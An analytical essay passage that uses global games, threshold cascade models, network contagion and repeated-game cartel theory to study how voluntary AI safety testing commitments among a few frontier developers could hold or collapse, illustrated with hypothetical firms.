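In 1998, Morris and Shin became the first to apply global games to currency attacks. A government promises to hold its currency at a fixed rate, and speculators decide whether to bet against it by selling. If enough of them sell, the government abandons the rate and the sellers profit. If too few sell, those who did lose their transaction costs.

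Suppose a successful attack earns each seller 4 and the transaction costs 1. A speculator at the switching point thinks the share of speculators who sell is equally likely to be anything from zero to 100 per cent. If the government would give up defending its currency only once 75 per cent sold, the attack has a 25 per cent chance of success and selling breaks even. Speculators would attack a slightly weaker government and leave a slightly stronger one alone. Extra currency reserves can therefore prevent an attack without being spent, because they change what speculators expect of one another.

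Public news affects these expectations in two ways. Each speculator learns something about the government and also learns what everyone else has just heard. Morris and Shin use this to explain why financial markets seem to overreact to central bankers who merely state the obvious. They also cite a study by Michael Chwe, in which advertisers paid more per viewer for the Super Bowl's huge audience when selling products that people value more if others buy them, such as computers, than when selling batteries.

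Suppose each firm's private estimate of c has a standard deviation of 1, and a public report puts c at 6 with a standard deviation of 2. The report is much less accurate than what each firm already knows, yet under their formula it moves the switching point from an expected cost of 5 to about 2.7. A firm that expects a cost of 3.6 after weighing both sources would have kept its promise if all its information had been private. Instead it leaves, because it knows that its rivals have read the same report, expects them to put the cost at about 4.1 on average, and expects them to make the same calculation about everyone else.

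A favourable report is equally powerful. If it put the cost at 4, the switching point would rise to about 7.3.

This suggests that changing a policy's text could be more dangerous than a worse breach in practice. If Birch quietly cuts its testing to nine days, rivals may find out one at a time, each unsure what the others have heard. But if Alder publicly deletes its promise of sixty days and keeps testing as before, everyone still sees the deletion and knows that everyone else has seen it.

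### How well the model fits a handful of firms

Currency markets have thousands of traders, but only a few companies build frontier models. Having so few firms makes the result less certain, though it does not move the cutoff if the firms are alike. At a cost of 4.8, each of five firms has about a 2 per cent chance of leaving by mistake, so the chance that at least one leaves is about 11 per cent.

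Differences between the firms make the outcome harder to predict. Frankel, Morris and Pauzner prove in *Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities* that there is still a single outcome with many players and choices, but that it may depend on fine details of the errors. When Morris and Shin, with two colleagues, added one large speculator to a crowd of small ones, the outcome depended on how well informed the large one was compared with the others. A leading AI developer probably knows more than its rivals about what the next model will cost and do. The cutoff of 5 is therefore only an illustration, and nobody could measure a real c precisely enough to use the cutoff as a forecast.

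The model can still accommodate some differences between developers. If one of the five is certain to leave, each of the other four knows that at most three of its four rivals will keep the promise. A firm at the switching point then expects 1.5 of them to keep it, so the cutoff falls from 5 to 3.75. If keeping the promise has a cost of 4, one firm that no longer cares about it could therefore end a commitment that the rest would have kept.

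Economists have also objected that both equilibria can return if public information is accurate enough compared with private information. In the example above, this would happen if the public report had a standard deviation of 1.5 instead of 2 and put the cost close to 5. A report of 6 with the same accuracy would still leave only one outcome. Morris, Shin and Yildiz (2016) list this objection first among the criticisms they discuss in *Common Belief Foundations of Global Games*, noting that where coordination matters, people's dealings with each other tend to produce public information, especially market prices. AI developers publish their policies and release dates, so the objection applies to them with some force.

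One reply is that Morris and Shin's argument depends on the uniform belief rather than the exact size of the errors. If firms remain unsure whether they are more or less worried than their rivals, the cutoff is still a reasonable guide. But the leading firms and governments also try to influence that belief. *Non-Laplacian beliefs in a global game with noisy signaling* (Edmond, 2018) adds an informed policy-maker who sends signals, and finds that the marginal player's belief is then far from uniform. If two equilibria do return, collapse is still just as possible but harder to predict.

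Finally, in the model all developers choose at once, but real developers can often watch each other, which could help. If Alder could bind itself visibly and permanently to keep the promise, Birch's best response in the two-firm game would be to keep it too. Alder knows this, so it would bind itself, and the bad equilibrium would disappear. But voluntary commitments aren't permanent, and seeing a rival abandon the promise can influence a firm as much as seeing it commit. Simultaneous choice is also fairly realistic for decisions that a firm makes months before rivals can see the results, such as the size of a testing team or the date of a launch.

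### What would keep a commitment standing

The model implies that the cost of keeping a commitment has to be below 5, and preferably well below it, so that a small shock does not push the group past the switching point. A cost between 5 and 10 is too high, even though every firm would still be better off if all kept the promise. Shared testing tools or a shorter waiting period would lower the cost. Customers who insisted on an industry-wide standard could raise the benefit. If the benefit of keeping the promise together rose from 10 to 14, the cutoff would rise from 5 to 7.

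A developer that is certain to stay also helps the others. If a law or contract bound one of the five, the cutoff for the remaining four would rise from 5 to 6.25. An agreement in the assurance game can therefore be useful without including everyone. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) makes a similar case for partial coordination, because it reduces uncertainty about how others will respond.

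Statements of good intent are less useful. According to Morris and Shin, players can reach the best outcome just by telling each other what they have observed if nobody benefits from misleading a rival into cooperating. AI developers do benefit, because they can win customers when a rival delays its model, so each has a reason to sound more committed than it is. Outside evaluators with real access would be more credible. They would also make secret defection harder, which matters most if the developers' situation is closer to a prisoner's dilemma than they say.

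Fast verification has a further advantage, because a firm that quickly learns its rival has left can leave too, rather than keep the promise alone. In the two-firm version, if this halved the loss from being the only firm to keep the promise, the cutoff would rise from 5 to about 6.7. This is a good argument for competitor clauses, since firms may keep a promise more readily if they know they can leave in time. But a clause may also make leaving more respectable, and so make staying less attractive by comparison. Morris and Shin find the same tension in lending. Collateral protects a lender if the borrower fails, but it also makes each lender more willing to pull out, which makes failure more likely.

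## Cascades: when each exit brings the next

A global game treats developers as nearly identical firms that all choose at the same moment, but real developers value safety to different degrees and can often see who has already left. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) presents a model with both features. Each person in a crowd has a threshold, the number of others who must already be rioting before that person joins. If 100 people have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the person with threshold 0 starts rioting, the person with threshold 1 joins, and the riot grows by one person at a time until it includes everyone. If someone with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, the riot ends with one rioter.

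The model works equally well for leaving and joining. Granovetter adapted it from Thomas Schelling's models of segregation, in which thresholds determine when residents move out of a neighbourhood. He applied it to people at a boring lecture who wait for others to walk out first. A developer's exit threshold is the number or share of other developers that must have abandoned a commitment before the developer does so. A cascade is a chain of exits in which each one brings about the next.

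Exit thresholds follow from the assurance game if developers have different costs. If a developer has seven rivals and keeping the promise costs it 4, it stays as long as more than 40 per cent of them stay, which means at least three. It leaves once five have gone, so its exit threshold is 5. A developer with a cost of 8 needs six of the seven to stay, so its threshold is 2. If the cost is above 10, the threshold is 0, and the developer leaves whatever the others do.

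### Eight developers

Suppose eight developers have made the same promise and have exit thresholds of 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7. Alder, with threshold 0, leaves for its own reasons. Birch has threshold 1, so it follows. Cedar has threshold 2 and sees two exits, so it leaves too. Each exit raises the total to the next firm's threshold, until all eight have left.

Suppose Cedar's threshold were 3 instead of 2, perhaps because a large customer had started to ask about testing. Alder and Birch would still leave, but the cascade would stop there because no remaining firm has a threshold of 2 or lower. Six firms would keep the promise, although the average threshold would have risen only from 3.5 to 3.625. But if any one of the six then left for an unrelated reason, the number of exits would reach three and all the others would follow.

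In the final case, Cedar's threshold is 2 again and Alder is not in the group. The other seven firms have thresholds from 1 to 7, so none will leave first, and the promise could last for years with perfect compliance. Then an outside shock, such as a takeover by an owner with no interest in the promise, forces one firm out. If that firm is Birch, nobody follows, because the next-lowest threshold is 2 and only one firm has left. If it is the most loyal firm, with a threshold of 7, Birch follows, then Cedar, and eventually everyone. In this group, the total number of exits always equals the threshold of the firm that the shock removes. Losing a more loyal firm does more damage because more firms with lower thresholds remain to follow it.

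Someone who saw the full collapse might conclude that the whole industry had been insincere. In the version with two exits, the same person might blame two rogue firms and praise the other six. Granovetter warns against this kind of inference, because nearly identical groups can produce opposite results.

We also can't infer from the thresholds whether anyone likes the outcome. Granovetter cites interviews with delinquent boys, most of whom did not think stealing was right but joined in because they would have lost status by refusing. All eight developers could likewise prefer that everyone had stayed. If Alder had foreseen the whole chain, it might not have left. The model leaves out this kind of foresight, since its members respond only to exits that have already happened.

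### The general rule

Let F(k) be the number of firms with an exit threshold of k or lower. If k firms have left, every firm with a threshold of k or lower will have left after the next round, so the number of exits goes from k to F(k). The cascade stops at the first k for which F(k) = k. The condition for a complete cascade among N members, given in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020), is that F(k) is greater than k for every k from 0 to N − 1.

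| Firms that have left (k) | F(k), Cedar's threshold is 2 | F(k), Cedar's threshold is 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 (stops) |
| 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | 6 | 6 |
| 6 | 7 | 7 |
| 7 | 8 | 8 |

For a large crowd, the same rule applies to shares. If r is the share that has acted so far and F is the cumulative distribution of thresholds, the share in the next round is F(r). The process settles where the graph of F first crosses the diagonal from above, at a point where F(r) = r.

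A small change in F can remove such a crossing. Granovetter gave 100 people normally distributed thresholds with an average of 25 and varied only the standard deviation. As it rose to about 12.2, the final number of rioters rose gradually to about six. Just beyond that point, the number jumped to nearly 100. The average threshold had not changed, but the wider spread meant that enough people had low thresholds to set off the rest.

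Zhong and Leonard (2019), in *A Continuous Threshold Model of Cascade Dynamics*, find a similar effect in a network of three clusters, one quick to respond, one slow and one in between. The response to an innovation stays contained when the quick and slow clusters differ only slightly, but becomes a sudden cascade when those clusters are large enough and differ enough, even though the average threshold is the same. An industry split between enthusiasts and sceptics may therefore be less stable than one where everyone is moderately committed.

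### Why averages mislead in small groups

Nobody knows the thresholds of real developers, so it makes sense to treat them as random. Fontanari (2026), in *Exact Solution of Granovetter's Threshold Model for a Finite Population*, derives the exact probability that a cascade stops at any given size when one member acts unprompted and the thresholds of the others are random. If each of the others is equally likely to have any threshold from 1 to N, the probability that exactly k members act is

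P(k) = C(N − 1, k − 1) × k^(k−2) / N^(k−1) × (1 − k/N)^(N−k).

The first factor counts the ways to choose the k − 1 followers. The second is the probability that the followers' thresholds let the exits continue until all of them have left. The third is the probability that every other developer has a threshold above k.

With eight developers, the formula gives a 39 per cent chance that nobody follows the first exit and a 12.5 per cent chance that all eight leave. Most of the group (at least five developers) leaves in 29 per cent of cases. The average is a little over three exits, but exactly three developers leave in only 9 per cent of cases, so a plan based on the average would prepare for an unlikely outcome.

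Fontanari's method also covers groups whose thresholds are generally lower or higher. The table applies it to eight developers, one of which leaves unprompted. A developer with a threshold of 8 never leaves.

| Average threshold of the other seven | Chance that nobody follows | Chance that all eight leave | Result in a very large crowd |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 | 5% | 50% | Everyone leaves |
| 4.5 | 39% | 12.5% | Borderline |
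| 5.8 | 90% | Under 1% | Almost nobody leaves |

A very large crowd has a sharp tipping point, and its average threshold shows which side of that point it is on. With only eight firms, the danger grows gradually as their average threshold falls, and chance strongly affects the outcome at every stage.

Macy and Evtushenko studied what happens when members sometimes act too early or too late by mistake. They kept Granovetter's critical case, with an average threshold of 25 per cent and a standard deviation of 12.2. In groups of 1,000, the mistakes carried the cascade across every gap in the thresholds, and everyone had joined within ten rounds. Groups of ten remained unpredictable, and even after 100 rounds the standard deviation between groups in the share that had joined was 21 percentage points, compared with 27 without mistakes.

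Macy and Evtushenko also found that mistakes could start a cascade in a group where nobody was willing to go first, but never stopped one that would otherwise have succeeded. Among developers, a missed testing deadline could start a cascade, as Alder's exit did, if rivals took it for a defection.

### Hidden preferences

Firms might not see a collapse coming even among themselves. Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, set out to explain why revolutions surprise the people who take part in them. In his model, a person choosing which side to support in public weighs the reward for being on that side, which grows with the number of people already there, against the discomfort of saying something they don't believe. While the opposition looks small, many people who dislike the government will praise it, which Kuran calls preference falsification.

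In one of Kuran's examples, nobody openly opposes the government. If people came to believe that 15 per cent of the population did, the belief would fade and support would return to normal. If they believed that more than 20 per cent did, so many would switch sides that others would follow, until the government had no support. In another example, no shift in beliefs, however large, could start a revolution. The two societies look equally calm from outside. Kuran measures the hidden danger as the size of the possible change minus the shift in beliefs needed to start it, which gives 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 in the unstable society and 0 in the stable one.

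Iran is his most detailed case. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Shah fled, a CIA study found the Shah's position very secure. Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, privately told associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would survive. As late as that December, Khomeini's lieutenants were looking for a country that would take him when his French visa ran out. Once the regime had fallen, people spoke freely about grievances they had kept quiet, and the revolution began to look inevitable. The revolutions in Eastern Europe in late 1989 surprised their leaders and participants too.

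Suppose eight developers have exit thresholds of 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 8. An accident forces out one of the two firms with a threshold of 8, which would never have left by choice, and nobody follows. Now suppose that two years of frustration with slow testing had lowered every threshold by one before the accident. No firm has changed its policy or shortened a test, and none has complained in public, because that would upset its staff and customers. The same accident now leads all eight firms to leave. Each firm knew only about its own frustration, so the collapse would surprise all of them, even though journalists would later find plenty of old memos that made it look predictable.

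Firms can hide exits as well as preferences, and this secrecy can delay a collapse but make it more abrupt. Granovetter notes that if people conceal what they have done, many thresholds may have been passed without anyone knowing. Three developers might quietly stop testing while the other five, with thresholds from 3 to 7, believe everyone is complying and keep testing. If a whistleblower then exposes all three at once, the remaining five leave one after another.

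Kuran's argument fits developers imperfectly. He assumes that each person ignores their own effect on the outcome because it is negligible, but a leading developer knows that its exit could change the whole industry. Developers also publish some of their conditions for leaving in competitor clauses, whereas few of the Shah's supporters would have announced theirs. The hidden preference could also be for more caution, since a chief executive who privately wants to slow down may say little about it to investors until a rival speaks first. A small event could then set off a cascade towards stricter commitments.

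### Who watches whom

In the model so far, every firm gives equal attention to every other. Granovetter illustrates unequal attention with a man whose threshold is 50 per cent, in a crowd of 100 of whom 48 are rioting. If he counted everyone equally, he would stay out. But 20 of the crowd are his friends, 15 of them are rioting, and he counts each friend twice. He therefore counts 63 rioters out of 120, or 52.5 per cent, and joins.

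In 2002, Duncan Watts placed thresholds on a random network in which each member watches only its neighbours, the members it has links with. A member acts once a certain share of its neighbours has acted. Watts called a member vulnerable if a single neighbour is enough to move it. For a member with k neighbours, that means a threshold of 1/k or lower. A single exit can grow into a global cascade, one that reaches a sizeable part of even a very large network, if

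Σ k(k − 1) p_k v_k > z,

where p_k is the share of members with k neighbours, v_k is the share of those members that are vulnerable, and z is the average number of neighbours.

The condition comes from tracing how an exit spreads along a link from one member to a neighbour. Members with many links are easier to reach, so the chance of arriving at one with k neighbours is k × p_k / z. If that member is vulnerable, it leaves too and puts pressure on its k − 1 other neighbours. Summing over all values of k gives the average number of further exits each exit causes, and the cascade grows if that number is above 1. If everyone has four neighbours, the average is three times the share of vulnerable members, so a global cascade is possible when more than a third are vulnerable.

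More links between firms can either help or hinder a cascade. An exit cannot spread far if firms have too few links, but if they have too many, a single exit is too small a share of the firms each one watches to make it leave too. A firm that watches 20 others, for example, will follow a single exit only if its threshold is 5 per cent or lower. Harris and Topaz (2026), in *Institutional Harm Through Threshold Cascades*, describe the range between these extremes as a "cascade window".

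The spread of exits also depends on whether one exit can ever be enough to move a firm. In simple contagion, a single contact may pass something on, as with a disease. Complex contagion needs reinforcement from several sources. Suppose ten firms sit in a circle and each watches the two nearest firms on each side. If seeing one exit is enough to make a firm leave, any single exit spreads to the whole circle. If each firm needs to see two exits, two neighbouring exits still spread to everyone, because the next firm along sees both. But two exits on opposite sides of the circle spread no further, because no firm sees more than one.

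News that a rival has cut its testing may spread by simple contagion, since an executive can believe the first report. The decision to do the same may spread by complex contagion, because the executive may want to see several respectable companies drop their commitments before risking the firm's reputation.

Members that never leave can also block a cascade. Wiedermann, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *A network-based microfoundation of Granovetter's threshold model for social tipping*, divide a population into people who certainly act, people who might act if others do, and people who never act. In one set of simulations, people who might act did so once more than half of their neighbours had. Large cascades were then possible if nobody was in the group that never acts, but none occurred when 44 per cent were, however many people acted from the start. When the threshold was only a fifth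 of neighbours, large cascades occurred even with 44 per cent never acting, provided that about 5 per cent acted from the start. A developer with a binding contract to keep testing could therefore keep others without such a contract from leaving, as long as they watch it and wouldn't leave after just one or two exits.

### Partners that need one another

Some commitments depend more directly on partnership. Developers might share the cost of a testing laboratory, for example, and each might find it worthwhile only while enough others keep paying. Network researchers study this by removing every member with fewer than K active partners, then repeating the check because each removal leaves others with fewer partners. The members left when no more can be removed form a K-core.

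A small example shows how suddenly participation can collapse. Ten firms are all partners of one another, and each stays only if it has at least six active partners. If one leaves, the remaining nine have eight partners each. After two more exits, seven firms have exactly six partners each, so none of the first three exits causes another. After a fourth exit, six firms have five partners each, so they all leave at once.

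*Vulnerability and Resilience of Social Engagement* (Wang, Cheng and Zhou, 2019) studies larger alliances in which each member has only a few possible partners. It shows that a catastrophic collapse cannot happen if no member needs more than two active partners. This is because a member pushed out by the loss of one partner must have had exactly as many as it needed. If it needed two, it has one partner left, so its exit can cause at most one more. If it needed three, its exit can push out two others, each of which may push out two more.

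They then looked at networks in which each member has six possible partners and needs three. If more than about 39 per cent of members are active, losing any one of them does little damage. Below that level, losing a single member can destroy a typical alliance. But down to about 20 per cent, the alliance can still survive if members who are about to drop out recruit willing outsiders to replace the partners they have lost. A few recruits were usually enough. If each member needs four partners, the two thresholds are much higher, at about 76 and 57 per cent.

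An alliance can also become more fragile without shrinking, in which case counting its signatories won't reveal the change. Wang, Cheng and Zhou started some simulations with alliances that had just survived a round of removals and that no single exit could destroy. They then let members come and go while keeping the total constant. Over time, more and more members became critical, meaning that losing any one of them would destroy the alliance.

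Their percentages come from theory for very large random networks and simulations with more than 32,000 members, so they can't be used to estimate when commitments among ten AI companies would collapse. The result about recruits may apply better to AI companies, but replacing a departed frontier developer with a small company would help only if the others considered the newcomer an adequate partner.

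### When firms change whom they watch

All these models keep the links fixed, but a developer can decide that a rival no longer matters. Suppose Cedar watches five rivals and will leave once 40 per cent of them are not keeping the promise. One rival has left, so the share is 20 per cent. If that rival then loses its customers in a scandal, Cedar may stop comparing itself with it. Cedar would then be watching four firms, all keeping the promise, and the share would fall back to zero.

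Attention can shift in a more dangerous direction. Starting again from 20 per cent, suppose a rival that has kept the promise falls behind technically, and Cedar instead starts watching a fast-growing new company that never made the promise. Two of Cedar's five rivals, or 40 per cent, are now working without the promise, so Cedar leaves, even though only one firm had broken it. The arrival of a strong competitor outside a commitment among frontier developers can have the same effect as an exit.

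If the other developers dismiss a defector as an outlier before they respond to its exit, they limit the damage to the commitments. This will be hard if the defector is winning their customers, because it remains a competitor even if they disapprove of it.

Changing links could also split an industry in two. Macy and Evtushenko recount that in models of culture, random behaviour eventually breaks down the boundaries between groups, unless people can change their ties, in which case the boundaries can survive. Careful developers might similarly compare themselves only with one another and keep their promise, while a second group races. This split would be more stable than a single network, but it would protect the public only from the careful group's models.

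### Does the shape of the network matter for ten firms?

Probably fewer than ten developers build models at the frontier, and all of them can read one another's announcements. If they all watch one another, every firm is linked to every other, and the network's shape can't vary. Granovetter's simpler rule therefore applies, rather than Watts's condition, which assumes a large, sparse network. The weight that firms give to one another's exits can still vary.

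Harris and Topaz provide an exact test for this. They model how harmful conduct spreads inside an institution such as a bank or police department, but the mathematics applies to any small group. Each member has a net threshold, the amount of peer pressure that would push it into acting, and each peer's action adds its own amount of pressure. The group can withstand any k initial exits if, for every member, the k strongest pressures its peers could exert add up to less than that member's net threshold. If the total reaches the threshold for even one member, some set of k exits will cause at least one more.

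Suppose ten developers each have a net threshold of 3, and each exit adds a pressure of 1 on every remaining developer. Any two exits cause no others, but a third makes the remaining seven leave. Now suppose one of the ten is a leader that the others follow and that ignores their exits. Its exit adds a pressure of 4 and each follower's adds 0.625, so the total pressure on a follower if all its rivals left would still be 9. The group can now survive the exits of four followers, which add a pressure of only 2.5, but the leader's exit alone makes all nine followers leave.

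With so few firms, each developer's choice of reference firm matters more than the pattern of links. A developer's policy gives some indication of which firms it watches. Anthropic's conditions about rivals, for example, concern those with highly capable models, so most signers of the Seoul commitments could leave without affecting those conditions. One developer might follow the technical leader, while another follows its closest competitor for business customers.

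One way to include investors, governments and staff in the model is through Harris and Topaz's baseline pressure, which doesn't depend on what peers are doing. If investors throughout the industry become less patient, this pressure rises for every developer at once. In the example with equal firms, an increase of 1 would cut each net threshold from 3 to 2, so two exits would be enough to make the remaining firms leave. The public record of compliance would not show this change, because no firm would have left yet.

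An outsider belongs in the network if it reacts to exits. An investor with stakes in several developers might see the first to leave gain customers and then press the others to leave too. A government might abandon a planned safety law because the leading firm has left, which would remove a reason for the rest to stay. If the government abandoned the law because of an election instead, that decision would be a common cause of any exits that followed.

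Pressure from staff may slow a cascade. If employees at other companies respond to the first exit by threatening to resign, their employers become less likely to abandon their own commitments. A model that includes only the developers could therefore overstate the danger as easily as understate it. Harris and Topaz extend their test to influences that counteract the spread.

### Estimating exit thresholds

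A competitor clause looks like a written exit threshold. One careless rival is enough to trigger OpenAI's clause or to end Anthropic's obligation to match careful rivals, so on paper both companies have a threshold of 1.

A clause shows when a company may change course, but the company might choose not to. It can also rewrite its policy and leave before the clause applies. The clauses concern rivals' models and safeguards, so a rival could meet the condition without having abandoned any promise. The text is best treated as a first guess at when a company will leave, to be revised after looking at what the company does.

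Past behaviour shows only a range for a developer's threshold. If a developer stayed after three others had left, and knew that they had, its threshold was at least 4. If it was the fourth to leave, its threshold was at most 3. It may have been 0, because the firm could have planned to leave anyway and taken longer to do so. Leaving early also doesn't prove that a firm disliked the promise most. In Egypt in 2011, moderates began the protests against President Mubarak, and the Muslim Brotherhood, a much older opponent of the government, joined late.

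Granovetter borrows an example from Max Weber to show how a common cause can look like imitation. When it starts to rain, people in a street all put up their umbrellas, mostly because of the rain rather than each other. If most members of a group have thresholds of either 0 or 100 per cent, a threshold model has little to explain. To distinguish imitation from a common cause among developers, a researcher could look for cases in which one firm faced the same outside pressure as the others but had not yet learned of their exits.

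Thresholds have predicted behaviour in at least one setting. Granovetter reports a study by David Dozier of family planning in 23 Korean villages between 1964 and 1973. Dozier used the order in which women in 18 villages adopted family planning to work out how thresholds depended on personal characteristics, then predicted the results in the other five. When those characteristics explained less than half of the variation in thresholds, the predictions were worse than those of ordinary statistical methods. When they explained more than half, the predictions became far better, and many were almost exactly right. However, some of the characteristics could not have been measured before the events they were used to predict.

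Researchers have only one AI industry to learn from. Thresholds are also specific to a situation, as Granovetter stresses, so a developer's readiness to drop a promise about watermarking may reveal little about its readiness to drop one about dangerous models. Wiedermann and colleagues think measuring individual thresholds is difficult, if not impossible, without knowing people's characteristics and interactions. Experiments on how large a minority must be to overturn a norm can control for these factors, but their participants are individuals, not companies.

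Small errors in the estimated thresholds would matter. The model predicts complete collapse for the eight developers with estimated thresholds from 0 to 7. But if the estimate for Alder is right and each of the other seven is equally likely to be correct, one too high or one too low, the chance that all eight leave is only about 19 per cent, and the chance that the cascade stops after one or two exits is about 37 per cent. Even with estimates this good, which would be remarkable, an analyst could not say whether the commitment would survive Alder's departure. The analyst could instead run the model with many plausible sets of thresholds to find which firm's exit does the most damage across them. That answer is likely to be more reliable than any single forecast, and it identifies the firm whose commitment is most worth securing.

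## Repeated competition, retaliation and AI race models

AI developers compete again with every new model, so a firm that breaks a safety commitment will face the same rivals later. Those rivals may then refuse to limit themselves again. Fear of this retaliation can lead firms to keep a shared commitment even in a prisoner's dilemma, where each firm would gain most by being the only one to break it.

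### How retaliation sustains a promise

Alder and Birch release models in rounds, and in each round they decide whether to keep their promise to test for sixty days. A round has four possible payoffs for Alder, and Birch's are the mirror image:

- T, the temptation, if Alder drops the promise while Birch keeps it
- R, the reward, if both keep it
- P, the punishment, if both drop it
- S, if Alder keeps it while Birch drops it.

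In a prisoner's dilemma, T > R > P > S. The discount factor, δ, is the value today of a payoff of 1 in the next round. A firm with a δ of 0.9 is patient, while one with a δ of 0.2 cares about little beyond the current launch.

Suppose both firms follow a trigger strategy. Each keeps the promise as long as everyone has kept it, and drops it for good after the first defection. If Alder never defects, it earns R in every round, which is worth

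R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1 − δ).

If it defects now, it earns T once. Birch then stops testing, Alder's best response is to stop too, and it earns P in every later round. That is worth

T + δP/(1 − δ).

Keeping the promise is at least as good if R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

S drops out because a firm weighing its own defection never receives it.

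If T is 5, R is 3 and P is 1, cooperation requires a δ of at least 2/4, or 0.5, so firms with a δ of 0.6 can keep their promise. Suppose a technical breakthrough then makes an early launch far more profitable and raises T to 9. Cooperation now requires a δ of at least 6/8, or 0.75, and both firms defect at the same time. Keeping the promise is still worth 7.5 to each firm, but the value of defecting has risen from 6.5 to 10.5. The tipping point for these firms is a T of 6, so an earlier rise from 5 to 5.9 would have had no visible effect.

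A breakthrough at one firm can make both firms drop the promise. If only Alder's temptation payoff rises to 9, Birch can work out that Alder is about to defect. Birch would rather earn P, the payoff when both defect, than S, the payoff for keeping the promise alone, so it defects in the same round as Alder.

A harsh trigger strategy deters defection well, but it means a single defection destroys the whole commitment. Clauses that let a developer weaken its safeguards in response to a competitor work partly like written triggers. OpenAI's requirement to stay more protective than its rival limits the damage but weakens the deterrent, because the rival keeps some of its advantage.

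The condition on δ shows only that a promise can last. However patient the firms are, there is also an equilibrium in which both break the promise in every round, because Alder gains nothing by testing if Birch never will. Patient firms in the repeated game therefore face much the same problem as firms in the assurance game, and a loss of confidence can end their promise even while the condition still holds.

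### When firms expect the race to end

Retaliation works only if there is a next round. Suppose the race ends with probability q after each round, and that payoffs after it ends do not depend on who kept the promise. The discount factor for payoffs in the next round then falls from δ to δ(1 − q).

With the original payoffs, the promise holds only if this product is at least 0.5. If the firms' δ is 0.6 and q is 10 per cent, the product is 0.54 and the promise holds. If they come to believe that q is 20 per cent, the product falls to 0.48 and they drop the promise immediately. Only their estimate of the race's expected length has changed, from ten rounds to five. News that one developer may soon gain a decisive lead could have this effect. If the winner stood to gain a large prize, the same news would also raise T.

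A known end date would make the promise harder to keep. Nobody can retaliate after the final round, so both firms defect in it. Neither firm then has a reason for restraint in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Firms are therefore more likely to keep the promise when they do not know when the race will end.

The Joint Executive Committee, an American railroad cartel of the 1880s, faced a similar problem. Its members set freight rates together and knew that demand would fall whenever the Great Lakes opened to shipping. Lobato and Walsh's *Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee, 1880-1886* models a simplified version in which demand falls permanently, and shows that the members cannot sustain the most profitable joint price even before the fall. In the real data, Lobato and Walsh found that the number of weeks until the lakes opened helped explain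 cuts in the official rate.

The railroads could respond to the coming change by lowering their price, which reduced the temptation to cheat. Developers who expected a race to end soon might likewise cut their promised testing period from sixty days to forty, then to twenty. If developers can adjust their commitments, they may weaken them gradually before the commitments collapse.

### Breakdown without a cheat

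In the models so far, each firm sees exactly what its rival did. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, studied firms that cannot see each other's output. The firms agree to restrict output to keep prices high. Each knows its own output and the market price, but the price also depends on demand, which nobody observes directly. A low price may therefore mean that a rival has overproduced or that customers are buying less.

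The firms therefore agree on a trigger price. Whenever the market price falls below it, they all return to competitive output for a set period and then resume their restraint. A firm that secretly produced a little more would earn a little more now, but would also make a price war more likely. In equilibrium these effects cancel out, so no firm cheats, and every firm can infer that no other firm has cheated. They still start a price war when weak demand pushes the price below the trigger, because if they excused low prices, overproduction would carry no penalty and they would all start to overproduce.

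Developers could face the same difficulty. If Birch launches a model three weeks earlier than expected, Alder may not know whether Birch cut its tests or automated them. Suppose such a suspicious sign appears in 5 per cent of rounds when both firms comply and in 50 per cent when one cheats, and that either firm responds by dropping the promise for good. With payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, firms with a δ of 0.9 still do best to comply. But they have a 40 per cent chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of losing the commitment to a false alarm within ten rounds. Firms with a δ of 0.6 could keep the promise if each could see exactly what the other did, but not under these conditions.

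Price wars in Green and Porter's model end after a set period, so the model produces abrupt recoveries as well as abrupt breakdowns. It assumes a stable industry, a signal that every firm sees, and firms that can't single out a suspected cheat for punishment. AI developers fit these assumptions poorly. Their industry changes quickly, and a developer could retaliate against one rival by refusing to share safety research with it. The exact equilibrium is unlikely to apply to them, but outsiders who see a commitment break down still can't conclude that someone cheated.

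### What cartels did

Porter (1983), in *A Study of Cartel Stability*, tested the theory on weekly data from the railroad cartel between 1880 and 1886. He rejected the hypothesis that changes in demand and costs could explain prices without any switches between cooperation and competition. Green and Porter give an example, with numbers close to his estimates, in which each cooperative week has a 2.5 per cent chance of starting a ten-week price war. On average, the firms cooperate for 40 weeks before each war, so a war starts about once a year.

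Later studies of the same cartel broadly agree that shocks mattered, but differ over which ones. *Theories of Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee* (Ellison, 1994) compared Green and Porter's theory with Julio Rotemberg and Garth Saloner's, in which firms are most tempted to cheat during a boom because cheating can win them more sales. It found some support for Green and Porter. *Corn Market Dynamics and the Joint Executive Committee (1880-1886)* (Mariuzzo and Walsh, 2009) found that unexpected shocks in commodity markets, rather than regular cycles in demand, set off the unstable periods. All these studies draw on one cartel over seven years, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement across several industries would be.

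Levenstein and Suslow (2006), in *What Determines Cartel Success?*, surveyed a much wider range of cartels. Average duration in their large samples ranged from 3.7 to 10 years. Many cartels failed within a year, while 12 to 37 per cent, depending on the sample, lasted ten years or more. In 19 industries that researchers had studied in detail, the median duration was six years, but a few cartels that lasted for decades raised the mean to fourteen. Potash producers formed eight cartels from 1877 onwards, which lasted between one and twenty years. For comparison, about 62 per cent of new American firms in one study closed within five years.

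Cartels occasionally failed because members cheated, but more often because outsiders entered the market or members could not agree on new terms when conditions changed. Successful cartels invested heavily in monitoring, through joint sales agencies or regular reports to one another or a third party. They much preferred this to price wars, which hurt every member.

The survey also casts doubt on the standard prediction that cooperation is harder with more firms. In the textbook model, a firm that cheats takes the whole market for one round and earns nothing afterwards, so n firms can cooperate only if δ is at least 1 − 1/n. This threshold is 0.5 for two firms and 0.8 for five. But in a sample of American cartels that Richard Posner studied, 64 per cent of those with more than ten members lasted six years or longer, against 52 per cent of the smaller ones. Large cartels almost always had an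 industry association to organise them, which may explain the result. Selection bias may also explain it, because prosecutors selected the sample and large cartels are easier to catch.

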